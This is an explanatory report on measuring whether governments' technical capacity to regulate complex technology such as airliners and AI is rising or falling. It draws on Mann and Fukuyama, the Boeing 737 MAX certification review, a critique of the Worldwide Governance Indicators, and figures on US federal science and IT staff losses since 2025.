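# Is state capacity to govern complex technology rising or falling, and how would we know?

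## What is state capacity, and what does a complex technology demand of it?

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, which includes collecting the taxes it sets, enforcing the laws it passes and delivering the services it promises. Technical capacity is the part of that ability that depends on specialist knowledge. A government needs it to regulate, buy or build something complicated, such as an airliner, a vaccine, a reactor or an AI system.

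The best time for very powerful AI to arrive depends partly on whether governments' technical capacity is rising or falling. If it is rising, governments would have better inspectors, better rules and quicker reactions to problems in twenty years than in ten, which is a reason to wait. If it is falling, waiting would make things worse in this respect. Any model of the best timing therefore includes an assumption about the trend, stated or not.

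### Power to command and power to carry out

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two things people mean when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out political decisions throughout its territory. Mann's example of a ruler with much despotic power but little infrastructural power is the Red Queen, who can have anyone within reach beheaded, but whose subjects are fairly safe when out of her sight. Modern democracies have little despotic power but much infrastructural power. They cannot execute people at will, but they can tax income at source and find almost anyone within a day.

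Despotic and infrastructural power vary independently. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tended to have a lot of both, yet Mann thinks neither mobilized its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain, which had little despotic power. Over the long run, infrastructural power has grown, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no trend.

State capacity is more or less what Mann calls infrastructural power. But Mann notes that the techniques behind its growth, such as literacy, coinage and fast communications, do not belong to the state, and everyone else gets them too. A state can therefore become far more capable than its predecessors without becoming more powerful relative to the people and firms it governs.

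Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, builds on Mann and defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. Fukuyama then lists four ways to measure it:

- Procedures: whether officials win their posts on merit, for example, and what technical qualifications they need.
- Capacity: the resources a government has, often measured by the tax it collects, and how professional its staff are.
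- Outputs, such as literacy, test scores and health.
- Autonomy: how much room officials have to use their own judgment. With too little, contradictory instructions tie them up. With too much, they start setting their own goals, as the armed forces of imperial Germany and Japan did when they took over foreign policy.

Fukuyama prefers to combine capacity with autonomy, because skilled professionals can make good use of discretion that one would not give to patronage appointees. He rejects outputs as a measure altogether. Test scores, for example, depend more on pupils' families and friends than on what the public sector contributes, so they are poor evidence about an education ministry. Services are also hard to measure, and schools judged by test results teach to the test. A police state may have little street crime because it tortures suspects, and few people would want to count that as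 good government.

Holt and Manning (2014), in *Fukuyama Is Right about Measuring State Quality*, side with Fukuyama against Robert Rotberg and Craig Boardman, who would judge governments by what they achieve. Comparing an agency with itself a few years earlier partly addresses Fukuyama's concern about judging by results, because the population an agency serves changes slowly. The comparison helps less with technology, because the product keeps changing.

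### Size, will and aims

A big government is not necessarily a capable one. Fukuyama points out that the United States raised far more tax during the two world wars than it does in peacetime, so its peacetime revenue reflects what Americans want from government rather than the most it could collect. He also cites Judith Tendler's work on a poor, under-resourced state in northeast Brazil that governed very well.

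A government that doesn't regulate a technology may lack the people to do it, or may not want to. These are hard to tell apart from outside, so inaction doesn't prove incapacity. Similarly, if an agency never uses a power, there is little evidence about whether it could.

Capacity is also distinct from the quality of a government's aims. Fukuyama treats governance as how well agents carry out what their principals want, but he concedes that separating execution from aims is awkward, since a state with ruthlessly efficient concentration camp guards is not obviously better governed than one whose guards take bribes. Governments becoming more capable is a reason to welcome a later arrival of powerful AI only if they use that capacity for tolerable ends, and we can't learn whether they will by measuring capacity.

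### Five tasks, and one piece of software

Governing a complex technology involves five tasks: finding out what the technology does, deciding on rules, buying or building what the government itself needs, enforcing the rules, and responding to accidents. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner is a useful case because outsiders later examined nearly all of this work. The aircraft had a new software function called MCAS, which countered the nose's tendency to pitch up. Two crashes followed, killing 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, then asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to review how it had approved the flight controls. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019),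 examines the approval process in detail.

The FAA did not find out enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed turns and then modified it for low-speed flight, which made a relatively benign system much more aggressive. The certification documents did not keep up with these changes and never presented MCAS as one complete function. MCAS was also removed from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of it either.

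Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer can certify a modified aircraft partly under older requirements, and some of those for the MAX dated from 1967. The panel found that the FAA and Boeing had followed this rule, and that it worked for discrete changes but did not deal adequately with how changes add up and interact. Some FAA guidance was also out of date.

For a regulator like the FAA, which does not build airliners, the choice to "buy or build" is mostly about expertise. It can hire specialists or rely on someone else's. In this case, the FAA delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate in this way, and the panel did not think the practice unsafe in itself. But an agency needs its own experts to check the work it delegates. The FAA had very few human-factors specialists on its certification staff, and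 some engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the aircraft.

The FAA office that supervised Boeing's delegates, the company engineers who made decisions for the FAA, also had to handle certification work and enforcement at the same time. The panel concluded that a shortage of resources may have left too few FAA specialists on the project. It also heard of undue pressure on the delegates.

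The FAA responded quickly to both crashes. The first was in October 2018, and nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive giving crews a procedure to follow. The second was in March 2019, and three days later the FAA grounded the MAX in the United States. The directive had not been sufficient, and the panel recommended that the FAA review how it analyzes risk and takes interim action after a fatal accident.

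MCAS was conventional software. Programs that learn from data make several of these tasks harder, as the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), explains in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*. Engineers can trace conventional software's behavior back to written requirements, but a machine-learning program's behavior is inseparable from its training data and learning process, so a regulator has to examine those as well and then watch for performance that degrades in service. EASA has had to develop test methods through a research project and now advises authorities to bring data and cybersecurity experts together with certification staff. It published a roadmap in May 2023 but did not propose detailed specifications until November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a further proposal, fitting the general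 framework to particular parts of aviation, would follow in 2026.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Input measures count what a government has, such as staff and money. Output measures count what it produces: rules, inspections, contracts. Outcome measures record what results, in safety, cost or time. (Fukuyama's "outputs", literacy and health among them, are outcomes in this vocabulary.)

The 737 MAX shows how measures of inputs and outputs can each mislead. A headcount of engineers in the FAA's Boeing office would not measure how well they understood the aircraft. The FAA issued the certificate, which would count as completed work in a tally of outputs. The panel warned that as systems grow more complex, compliance with every applicable regulation does not necessarily ensure safety.

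Measuring outcomes would not have solved the problem, because they looked superb. The panel's chair opened the findings by noting that US airlines had lost one passenger in more than ten years, and that the world average was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Accidents this rare are a slow and noisy measure of risk. A fleet that makes a million flights a year, with one fatal crash per three million flights, should have one or two crashes over five years. If the true risk doubled, it should have about three, but chance could easily produce either number at either level of risk.

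A review like the panel's gives a much better view because the reviewers examine the work itself. But governments tend to commission such reviews after disasters, so the reviews over-represent failure. Each also covers only one agency at one moment.

### Why technology gets ahead

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law and institutions that govern it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on AI policy, treats it as structural. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) lists three causes: technologies that build on one another, a public that quickly comes to expect more of them, and a government that has grown more dysfunctional. Only the third cause implies that state capacity has fallen, because the first two could open a gap even if government were improving.

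*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes the dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, people and businesses have adapted to the technology, and change has become slow and expensive. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma": early action on AI may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed. They add that the pace of development makes it harder for institutions to build governance capacity.

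Collingridge saw ways to ease the dilemma, which Genus and Stirling (2018) stress in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that can be corrected later, and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations. The record since 1980 is also better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes in managing risk. Their risks are hard to calculate, but a fairly small number of competent organizations run the equipment, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The article finds risk management harder where a technology is diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, a description that fits general-purpose AI rather well.

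### Capacity relative to demand

Demand here means how much a government must find out, write rules for, buy, enforce and clean up because of a technology, and how difficult each of these tasks is. Capacity relative to demand is technical capacity divided by demand, so it can fall even while capacity rises, if demand grows faster.

If an agency's capacity grows 2% a year and the demand on it grows 10%, the ratio of capacity to demand after *t* years is (1.02 / 1.10)^*t* times its starting value. After five years, capacity has risen about 10% and demand about 61%, so the ratio has fallen to about 69% of its starting value. It halves in a little over nine years. The agency is falling behind demand even though its capacity is greater than ever.

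Fukuyama cites a precedent for this idea, Joel Migdal's argument that a state's ability to regulate depends on its capacity relative to how well society organizes itself, so two equally capable states can get different results. Demand has no natural unit, and the 10% above is only an illustration. Demand can also fall when a design stays stable, because operating experience accumulates and the regulator's job gets easier. An agency that starts with spare capacity can let its ratio of capacity to demand fall for years without harm.

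Delays in governing a technology are easier to measure. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) is about robots, but its method would also apply to other technologies. Liu asks how long a technology's effects take to become reliably visible, how long institutions then take to respond, and how long help takes to reach the people affected. A response counts only if it is substantive, such as a change in an enforceable obligation or a formal regulatory review, which excludes speeches and preliminary consultations. Coverage also matters, because a government may respond promptly but see only a few of the deployments.

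### Transformative AI, and which state

The demand that matters most for the timing question would come from transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016) defined this in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI would meet one of his more detailed criteria if it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers. The definition depends on the size of the change, so AI could qualify without matching people at everything.

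The definition of "transformative AI" is loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would involve. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) reports that most people who encounter the term misunderstand it. Still, a transition near that size would add to the work of labor ministries, courts, tax offices and armed forces as well as AI regulators.

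The capacity of those bodies may not rise or fall together. Fukuyama notes that Brazil has "islands of excellence" that a national average would miss, and he criticizes country scores such as the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators for treating a nation as one unit. In India, he wanted stricter rules for the agency that auctioned radio spectrum and fewer political instructions for Hyderabad's water authority. A country's central bank can improve while its aviation regulator loses engineers, and either may differ from its counterpart abroad.

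## Do international indices show governments getting better or worse?

The most widely used international scores suggest that governments became somewhat more effective between the mid-1990s and about 2016, and have made no clear progress since. For most individual countries, including the United States, the change is too small to distinguish from noise. The scores also measure very little about technical capacity, so a country's aviation regulator could get much worse without affecting them.

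The World Bank has published the Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) since 1999. They score more than 200 economies on six dimensions, two of which come close to measuring state capacity. Government Effectiveness covers public services, the civil service, policymaking and the credibility of a government's decisions. Regulatory Quality covers a government's ability to make and carry out policies that promote private business. The other four are Voice and Accountability, Political Stability, Rule of Law and Control of Corruption.

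The World Bank compiles the WGI from 35 existing sources. Of these, 14 are surveys of households and firms, and 21 are ratings by experts at development banks, campaign groups, research institutes and companies that sell risk assessments. All of them record opinions, which makes the WGI a perception-based indicator. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) defend this choice in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*. They argue that people act on what they believe about their government, that corruption rarely leaves a paper trail, and that a government can pass a law to please an index more easily than it can change what firms experience. But they concede that ideology, expectations and recent events can influence perceptions.

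### From opinions to a score

The World Bank team first converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 1. For example, an answer of 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 becomes (2 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.33. When a source has several questions about one dimension, the team averages the answers so that extra questions don't give the source more influence.

This leaves the problem that some sources mark more generously than others. Two sources may both use a ten-point scale, but one gives nearly every country between 6 and 10 while the other uses the whole range. The team deals with this through an unobserved components model, a statistical method that treats each source as a noisy reading of something nobody can observe directly. The current version is:

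y(c, k, t) = α(k) + β(k) × [g(c, t) + ε(c, k, t)]

- y(c, k, t) is the score that source k gives country c in year t.
- g(c, t) is the country's true level of governance, which the team wants to estimate. Zero is the world average over the whole period, one unit is the standard deviation across countries, and nearly all countries fall between −2.5 and 2.5.
- α(k) is the score that source k would give, on average, to a country at zero.
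- β(k) is how much the source's score rises when true governance rises by one unit.
- ε(c, k, t) is the source's error, with variance σ²(k). It includes mistakes by the raters and also any mismatch between the question and the dimension it stands for.

Suppose a source gives a score of 0.7 to a country at zero on the governance scale, and adds 0.1 for each unit of governance. A country it scores at 0.8 is then (0.8 − 0.7) / 0.1 = 1 unit above zero.

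A country's estimate is a weighted average of these translated scores, pulled slightly toward the world average. Each source's weight is proportional to its precision, 1/σ²(k), so a source with half the error variance gets twice the weight. The standard error is 1 / √(1 + S), where S is the total precision of the sources that cover the country. The 90% margin of error is ±1.64 standard errors.

A typical country's score is based on about nine sources, according to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Nine equally precise sources, each with a σ of 0.61, would give a standard error of 0.2, compared with 0.52 for one such source. Cutting the standard error to 0.1 would take about 37 such sources, more than the WGI has in total, so these margins of error will not shrink much.

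Nobody can observe the errors, so the team infers each source's precision from how closely it agrees with the others. This makes sense if the sources err independently. If they copy one another or share a bias, their agreement makes them look more precise than they are.

### The world average

Until the 2024 edition, the model fixed the world average at zero in every year and let each source's marking scheme, α and β, change from year to year. When a source's average rose, the model treated the rise as more generous marking, so if every government had improved by the same amount, no score would have changed.

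The December 2025 revision instead assumes that each source's marking scheme stays constant and lets the world average move. It also recalculates all the scores back to 1996 and adds a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is an imaginary country with top marks from every source with global coverage, and 0 is one with bottom marks. The new assumption is more useful for studying trends, but the scores cannot confirm it, because when ratings rise everywhere, governments may have improved or raters may have become more lenient.

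On the new method, the world averages for Government Effectiveness and Regulatory Quality have risen significantly since 1996, with Regulatory Quality rising more. Average Regulatory Quality was significantly above its 1996 level in every year from 2005 to 2024, although this comparison doesn't show that it kept rising after 2005. Government Effectiveness rose until about 2016 and fell slightly after 2020, which Jiang and colleagues link to the COVID-19 pandemic. The revised series ends in 2024, so it doesn't cover the US staff losses of 2025 and after.

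| Dimension | Economies with a higher score in 2024 than in 2004 | World average since 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Government Effectiveness | 65.3% | Significant rise until about 2016 |
| Political Stability | 57.1% | Small early rise, later reversed |
| Regulatory Quality | 55.6% | Significant rise, the largest of the six |
| Control of Corruption | 51.0% | No clear trend |
| Voice and Accountability | 48.3% | Small early rise, later reversed |
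| Rule of Law | 46.8% | No clear trend |

A year earlier, the WGI's founders, Kaufmann and Kraay, had looked for such trends in data up to 2023 and found only small fluctuations. Their paper, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2024), let the world average move in a similar way. The two teams used somewhat different sources and assigned some questions to different dimensions. A statistically significant rise can also be small, and Jiang and colleagues call past global trends "negligible" when they explain the new model.

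The significance test also has a problem. It drops a random tenth of the economies, averages the rest and repeats this 1,000 times to get a margin of error for the world average. This measures how much the average depends on which countries are in the sample, but it does not detect raters becoming more lenient or the effect of adding new sources, and the WGI had only 11 sources in 1996. The resulting margins are also about a third as wide as those from the standard formula for the error of an average. Government Effectiveness ratings probably did rise, but it is less certain that governments improved by as much.

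### When is a country's change real?

Most changes in a country's Worldwide Governance Indicators scores are within the margin of error. Averaged across the six dimensions, about 7% of economies improved by more than that margin between 2004 and 2024, and about 6% declined by more than it. For Government Effectiveness, only about 0.5% declined that much, or roughly one economy. Significant changes are even rarer over shorter periods. Kaufmann and Kraay found that only 0.2% of one-year changes and 7% of ten-year changes were significant.

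The World Bank's rule of thumb is that a difference between two scores is not significant if their 90% intervals overlap. With a standard error of 0.2, each interval extends 1.64 × 0.2 = 0.33 either side of the score, so two scores must differ by about 0.66 before their intervals separate. HistorySaid's *United States*, a web page of republished WGI scores for 2022, ranks Germany 25th on Government Effectiveness with 1.29 and Slovenia 37th with 1.07, so a fall of 0.66 would take Germany far below Slovenia.

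This rule is stricter than a direct test of whether the difference between the two scores could be zero. If the errors in the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28, and a difference of 1.64 × 0.28 = 0.46 is enough at the same 90% level.

Under the overlap rule, chance alone would make about 1% of unchanged countries look significantly better and another 1% significantly worse. The share of economies that improved, 7%, is well above this, so some of those improvements must be genuine. The 0.5% that declined in Government Effectiveness is no more than chance would produce. Large falls in perceived effectiveness have therefore been very rare, though a fall of a third of a unit could go undetected in the WGI.

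HistorySaid's *United States Average Government Effectiveness 1996-2025* gives the United States a score of 1.55 in 2010 and 1.22 in 2023, and Trading Economics' *United States* gives the same 2023 figure. Over those years the country fell from 18th place to 25th. These numbers appear to come from the older version of the Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI), which measures countries against a fixed world average, so part of the fall may reflect improvement elsewhere. More than half of the drop in score came in 2020 alone. Starting from 2010 also makes the decline look larger, because that year had the highest score in the period, and unusually high scores tend to be followed by lower ones.

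The fall of 0.33 fails both tests if the standard error is 0.2. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in four. But the errors in the two years are probably not independent. A source that overrated the United States in 2010 may well have overrated it in 2023, and that error would cancel out when one year's score is subtracted from the other's. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the threshold would drop to about 0.33, and the American decline would be on the edge of significance. So there is some evidence of decline, but not much.

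The WGI are no better at separating the leading Western countries. In 2022, Germany scored 1.29, the United States 1.26, the United Kingdom 1.24 and France 1.17, and these differences are well within the margins of error. China scored lower than all four, though its score had risen over the previous decade.

### Do the raters share the same mistakes?

The margins of error above assume that the sources' errors are independent. If nine sources with a σ of 0.61 had errors correlated at 0.3, the standard error would be 0.35 instead of 0.2. Most of the changes now counted as significant would no longer be significant.

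One reason to expect shared errors is a halo effect, in which raters see a growing economy and conclude that its government must be good. Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank made this objection in *Growth and Governance* (2007), and also argued that the ratings reflect what business wants from government. The world trend fits a halo effect fairly well, since perceived effectiveness weakened after the pandemic recession. But it had been rising through the 2008 financial crisis, which is slight evidence against a halo effect.

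Kaufmann and Kraay tested indirectly for shared errors. They reasoned that commercial risk raters might copy one another but would be less likely to copy surveys of business managers. If copying were common, the raters should agree more with one another than with the surveys, and their agreement should grow over time. For five of the six dimensions, the raters agreed no more with one another than with the surveys, and their agreement showed little sign of growing in any of them.

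This is decent evidence against copying. It is much weaker evidence against a halo effect, because managers read the same economic news as risk analysts and may draw the same conclusion. An error common to both groups would raise both correlations equally, so the test would not detect it. Kaufmann and Kraay describe their evidence as suggestive but not conclusive.

The World Bank's other checks test how much the scores depend on the choice and weighting of sources. When Jiang and colleagues left out one source at a time, the new scores had correlations of 0.96 or more with the originals. When they gave every source the same weight, the correlations for 2024 were at least 0.97. These results show that countries as different as Denmark and Somalia get clearly different WGI scores whichever method is used. They are less reassuring about trends, because two sets of scores with a correlation of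 0.97 still typically differ by about 0.25 for a given country, which is three-quarters of the American decline since 2010. Some of that gap would stay constant and drop out of a comparison between years, but we can't tell from these checks how much.

When a source has no new data for a year, the team normally reuses the last available figure. They also tested leaving these gaps empty, which hardly changed the scores. Reusing old figures does smooth the series, though, so a sudden change in a government's performance may show up late.

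*Reproducibility Package for The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Romano, Loayza and colleagues, 2026) provides the code, which another World Bank team verified before publication, but outsiders who want to repeat all of the work must buy the data from commercial raters. Those raters supply about 40% of the data points behind Government Effectiveness.

Ideological bias is a particular concern for Regulatory Quality. Its inputs include the Heritage Foundation's ratings of financial and investment freedom, and questions about price controls, the burden of regulation and whether labor rules hinder business. A government that introduced strict, well-designed safety rules for AI might score lower, at least among managers who found the rules a nuisance. Adding other sources dilutes this bias but cannot remove it, because the World Bank defines the dimension by the promotion of private business.

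Changing expectations can also distort trends. If citizens come to expect government websites to work as well as commercial ones, a government that improves more slowly than private firms may get worse ratings. Kaufmann and Kraay acknowledge that some sources may grade countries against one another, in which case those sources' averages would stay flat however much governments improved.

### Indices that do not rely on the same opinions

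An index built from different material would be a useful check on the WGI. The best-known alternative, *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021) by Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman, combines 21 indicators for 1960 to 2015. It distinguishes the capacity to raise revenue, keep order and administer, and estimates a single underlying level of capacity with a statistical model broadly similar to the World Bank's. Some of the inputs are records, such as tax revenue, the number of soldiers and how regularly a country holds a census. Others are expert ratings, including some from sources the WGI also use, so agreement between the two indices is not fully independent confirmation. Since the data end in 2015, they can't show whether progress stalled after 2016.

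*An Index Measuring State Capacity, 1789–2018*, by Colin O'Reilly and Ryan Murphy (2022), covers a much longer period. The index is built from expert ratings collected by the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) research project. It is suited to tracking how states grow over generations. Its nineteenth-century scores depend on what present-day experts know about the officials of that time, and even for recent years it isn't designed to detect an agency losing its engineers over a decade.

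V-Dem also asks experts whether public officials are rigorous and impartial in performing their duties. Several experts rate each country, and a model adjusts for differences in how harshly they rate. V-Dem's ratings feed four of the six WGI dimensions but not Government Effectiveness or Regulatory Quality, so this measure is more independent of those two than most. However, it mainly captures whether officials apply the law without favoritism, so a country could score well even if its inspectors don't understand the software they inspect.

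The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has two indices that measure something closer to technical capacity. Its indicators of regulatory policy score governments from 0 to 4 on consulting the public, assessing the likely impact of new rules and reviewing old ones. Average scores rose between the 2015 and 2021 editions. On its Digital Government Index, the average member scored 0.61 out of 1, according to The Living Library's *Government at a Glance 2025*, an excerpt from the OECD report of the same name. Governments made only 47% of their high-value datasets openly available.

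Both OECD indices depend largely on what governments report about their own policies and procedures. A government can score well for requiring an impact assessment for every new rule, even if it employs no one who can predict the impact.

### Form without function

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock think this gap between procedure and ability explains a good deal of failed development. They argue in *Building State Capability* (2017) that weak states copy the visible features of successful ones, such as an independent agency or a modern procurement law, without acquiring the ability to do the work. They call this isomorphic mimicry, after harmless animals that survive by looking like dangerous ones. Weak states benefit from copying because donors and investors can see a new law much more easily than they can tell whether officials apply it.

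They also rated only eight of 102 historically developing countries as having strong capability, and 49 as having weak or very weak capability. In 36 of those 49, capability had been falling in recent decades. If trends continued, only about 13 of the 102 would have strong capability by the end of the twenty-first century.

Andrews and his co-authors' forecasts are less solid than their account of mimicry. The forecasts rest on perception-based scores, including the WGI, and extend fairly short trends over most of a century. The WGI of the time also measured each country against a fixed world average, so a country that improved more slowly than the rest would have appeared to decline. This may partly explain why they found so much deterioration while the revised WGI show almost no significant falls in Government Effectiveness. But even the revised WGI give little reason to expect weak states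 to catch up soon, because only about 7% of economies improved significantly in twenty years.

More recently, the Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *2026 Ibrahim Index of African Governance Index Report* (2026) found that overall governance in Africa was slightly better in 2025 than in 2016. Gains in economic opportunity and human development outweighed losses in security, rights and participation, and infrastructure improved most. Rule of law and justice got worse for over 80% of Africa's population. A country's overall score can therefore rise because its roads improve, even while its courts get worse.

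### How little of this is about technical competence

The inputs to the WGI's Government Effectiveness indicator also include the quality of roads and primary schools, the efficiency of ports and trains, satisfaction with public transport, whether firms find electricity supply an obstacle, and, in some regions, satisfaction with trash collection. Countries tend to build roads and power lines as they get richer, so these inputs may account for some of the worldwide rise. They are reasonable measures of a government, but they have little to do with whether officials can evaluate a reactor design.

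Only a few of the more than 400 inputs to the WGI come close to measuring a state's capacity to govern complex technology. Two commercial raters grade the quality of the bureaucracy as a whole. One source, which covers only African countries, includes questions on whether civil servants are appointed on professional criteria, whether the national statistics office produces timely data, and whether there is "a functioning safety monitoring system for air transport". That last question is the closest the WGI come to measuring the technical regulation of an industry.

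None of the questions behind the American score cover the gaps in expertise that reviewers found at the FAA in the Boeing 737 MAX case. Hiring a hundred capable AI specialists would also not directly change a government's score.

The Cayman Islands and the United States tied at 1.26 in the 2022 Government Effectiveness ranking. Both may well provide good public services by world standards, but nobody would expect the Cayman Islands to certify a new airliner or test a frontier AI model. The World Bank's *What are the WGI?* warns that the scores are often too coarse to guide specific reforms.

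General and technical competence may still be related, since a government that pays its staff on time and hires on merit will probably find it easier to recruit engineers. But citing the WGI as a reason to expect better AI regulators in twenty years assumes that technical competence improves with general competence, and none of these indices tests that assumption. Testing it would require records of the specialists that governments employ, or direct tests of what agencies can do.

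## Are governments gaining or losing technical staff?

In 2025 the US government lost a larger share of its physical scientists than it had in the previous 26 years combined. Before that, the number of physical scientists had been falling slowly while the number of IT specialists rose. Over roughly the same period, Britain has been trying to add digital specialists and Australia has added civil servants of all kinds, so not all governments are shrinking in the same way. These figures are headcounts, so they don't measure how good the specialists are.

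### The American record before 2025

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, records the occupation, age, pay and length of service of most federal civilian staff. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) uses those records in a set of dashboards, *Federal Employees in the Physical Sciences and Engineering*, which counts over 170,000 physical scientists and engineers in March 2024, about 7% of the civilian workforce. *Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang 2026) reports that the number of physical scientists had fallen 8% since 1998, or about a third of a percent a year.

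The number of IT specialists in the US federal government rose steadily from 2012, according to Nextgov's *Analysts See ‘First Glimmers of Sustained Growth’ in Under-30 Federal IT Workforce* (2020). There were 84,669 in December 2017, roughly 4% of federal staff. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service, found that their number again grew faster than the federal workforce as a whole in fiscal 2023, partly because agencies were hiring quickly to carry out new infrastructure and semiconductor laws.

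But federal IT specialists were getting older. Nextgov's *The Government's Tech Talent Gap is (Still) Getting Worse* (2018) found 4.64 IT specialists aged 60 or over for each one under 30, up from 1.8 about a decade earlier. The ratio rose mainly because the number of older staff grew, rather than because the number of younger staff fell. The under-30s' share hit a low of 3.2% in 2017 and had recovered only to just over 4% by fiscal 2023. The federal workforce as a whole aged much less, from an average of 46.3 years in 2000 to 47.2 in 2023, according to USAFacts' *Six charts on the age of federal workers*. An older workforce can still be capable, since someone who has looked after a tax system for thirty years may be the only person who understands it. But many of these specialists will retire at about the same time, with few younger colleagues to take over what they know.

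Lower federal pay makes these people harder to replace. The Congressional Budget Office's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees* found that federal workers with a professional degree or doctorate earned about 23% less than similar people in private firms in 2005–2010. A later edition, *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024), found that the gap had widened to about 29%. Federal workers with only a bachelor's degree went from earning roughly the same as their private-sector counterparts to earning about 10% less.

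Federal benefits narrow the gap at the top to about a fifth, or $97 an hour against $122. Meanwhile, federal workers with no more than a high school education earned about 17% more than their private counterparts. The pay system is therefore least competitive for the people on whom technical capacity most depends. (The top category also includes doctors and lawyers, so the gap for a software engineer could be larger or smaller.)

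### The fall since January 2025

The Trump administration froze most hiring in January 2025 and offered staff the Deferred Resignation Program. Those who accepted agreed to leave by September 30, or by December 31 if eligible to retire, and spent much of the time until then on paid leave. By September 2026, 141,084 people had left this way, according to OPM's *Workforce Changes*. Agencies also fired many probationary employees, who are usually in their first year and easier to dismiss.

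Estimates of the total loss differ somewhat:

- OPM subtracts recorded departures from recorded hires, and gets a net loss of 258,108 people between January 20, 2025 and September 2026.
- Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh (2026), in *Trauma, Not Dignity*, put the loss at about 280,000, or 12.1%, between January 2025 and August 2026.
- GAO, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a fall of nearly 256,000, or more than 11%, at 22 large agencies between December 2024 and January 2026.

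Comparing headcounts gives a figure close to Moynihan and colleagues' estimate. The government had 2,313,216 civilian employees in September 2024, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, and 2,017,021 two years later, according to OPM's *Workforce Size & Composition*. That is a fall of about 296,000, but OPM's *Release Notes* (2026) disclose that roughly 10,000 Army records are missing from the later figure. Allowing for those, the fall is about 286,000, or 12.4%. The true figure is probably between 11% and 12.5%, and the differences between the estimates don't matter much for the question of capacity.

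Turnover was higher than the net figures suggest. At the 22 agencies in GAO's data, nearly 378,000 people left during 2025 and about 127,000 joined. Moynihan and colleagues calculate that about one in six federal employees left within a year.

*Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) compared federal employees with state and local government staff, who faced the same economy but not the same policies. Federal employment and engagement at work fell relative to state and local levels and stayed lower. The administration's policies, which were meant to shrink the workforce, are therefore by far the most likely explanation, rather than a change in the wider job market.

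### Scientists and engineers

The magazine *Science* analyzed US Office of Personnel Management records in January 2026 and found that 10,109 people with PhDs in STEM or health had left the federal government in 2025. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science* repeats this figure. Those who left made up 14% of the STEM PhDs employed by the government at the end of 2024, according to Futurism. At the 14 agencies *Science* examined, 11 left for each one who joined, a net loss of 4,224, according to a press release from the advocacy group Stand Up For Science (2026).

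The 10,109 figure includes everyone who left, across the whole government, even people who would have retired anyway, while 4,224 is departures minus hires at the 14 agencies. At 11 departures per hire, a net loss of 4,224 implies about 4,650 departures and 420 hires.

PhDs seem to have left the government at much the same rate as everyone else. Their numbers fell by 14%, and Futurism puts all federal departures that year at over 335,000, which is also about 14% of the workforce. But the government hired fewer PhDs relative to the number who left. Eleven PhDs left for each one hired, compared with about three departures per hire in GAO's data on large agencies.

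Zhang's figures for physical scientists tell a similar story. Their number fell 12% from 2024 to 2025, slightly more than the roughly 10% fall in the whole workforce at the time. Some science agencies lost far more:

| Agency | Staff lost since January 2025 | Departures in 2025 through deferred resignation |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Over 30% | Over half |
| NASA | 24% (12% in the first count) | 63% in the first count |
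| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | About 20% | Under 20% |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | 17% | About 80 of more than 700 |

Of these agencies, NIST matters most directly for AI because it houses the federal government's AI testing center. Few of the staff it lost left through deferred resignation. At NIH, 807 people lost their jobs in formal layoffs, including 340 in contracting and program management.

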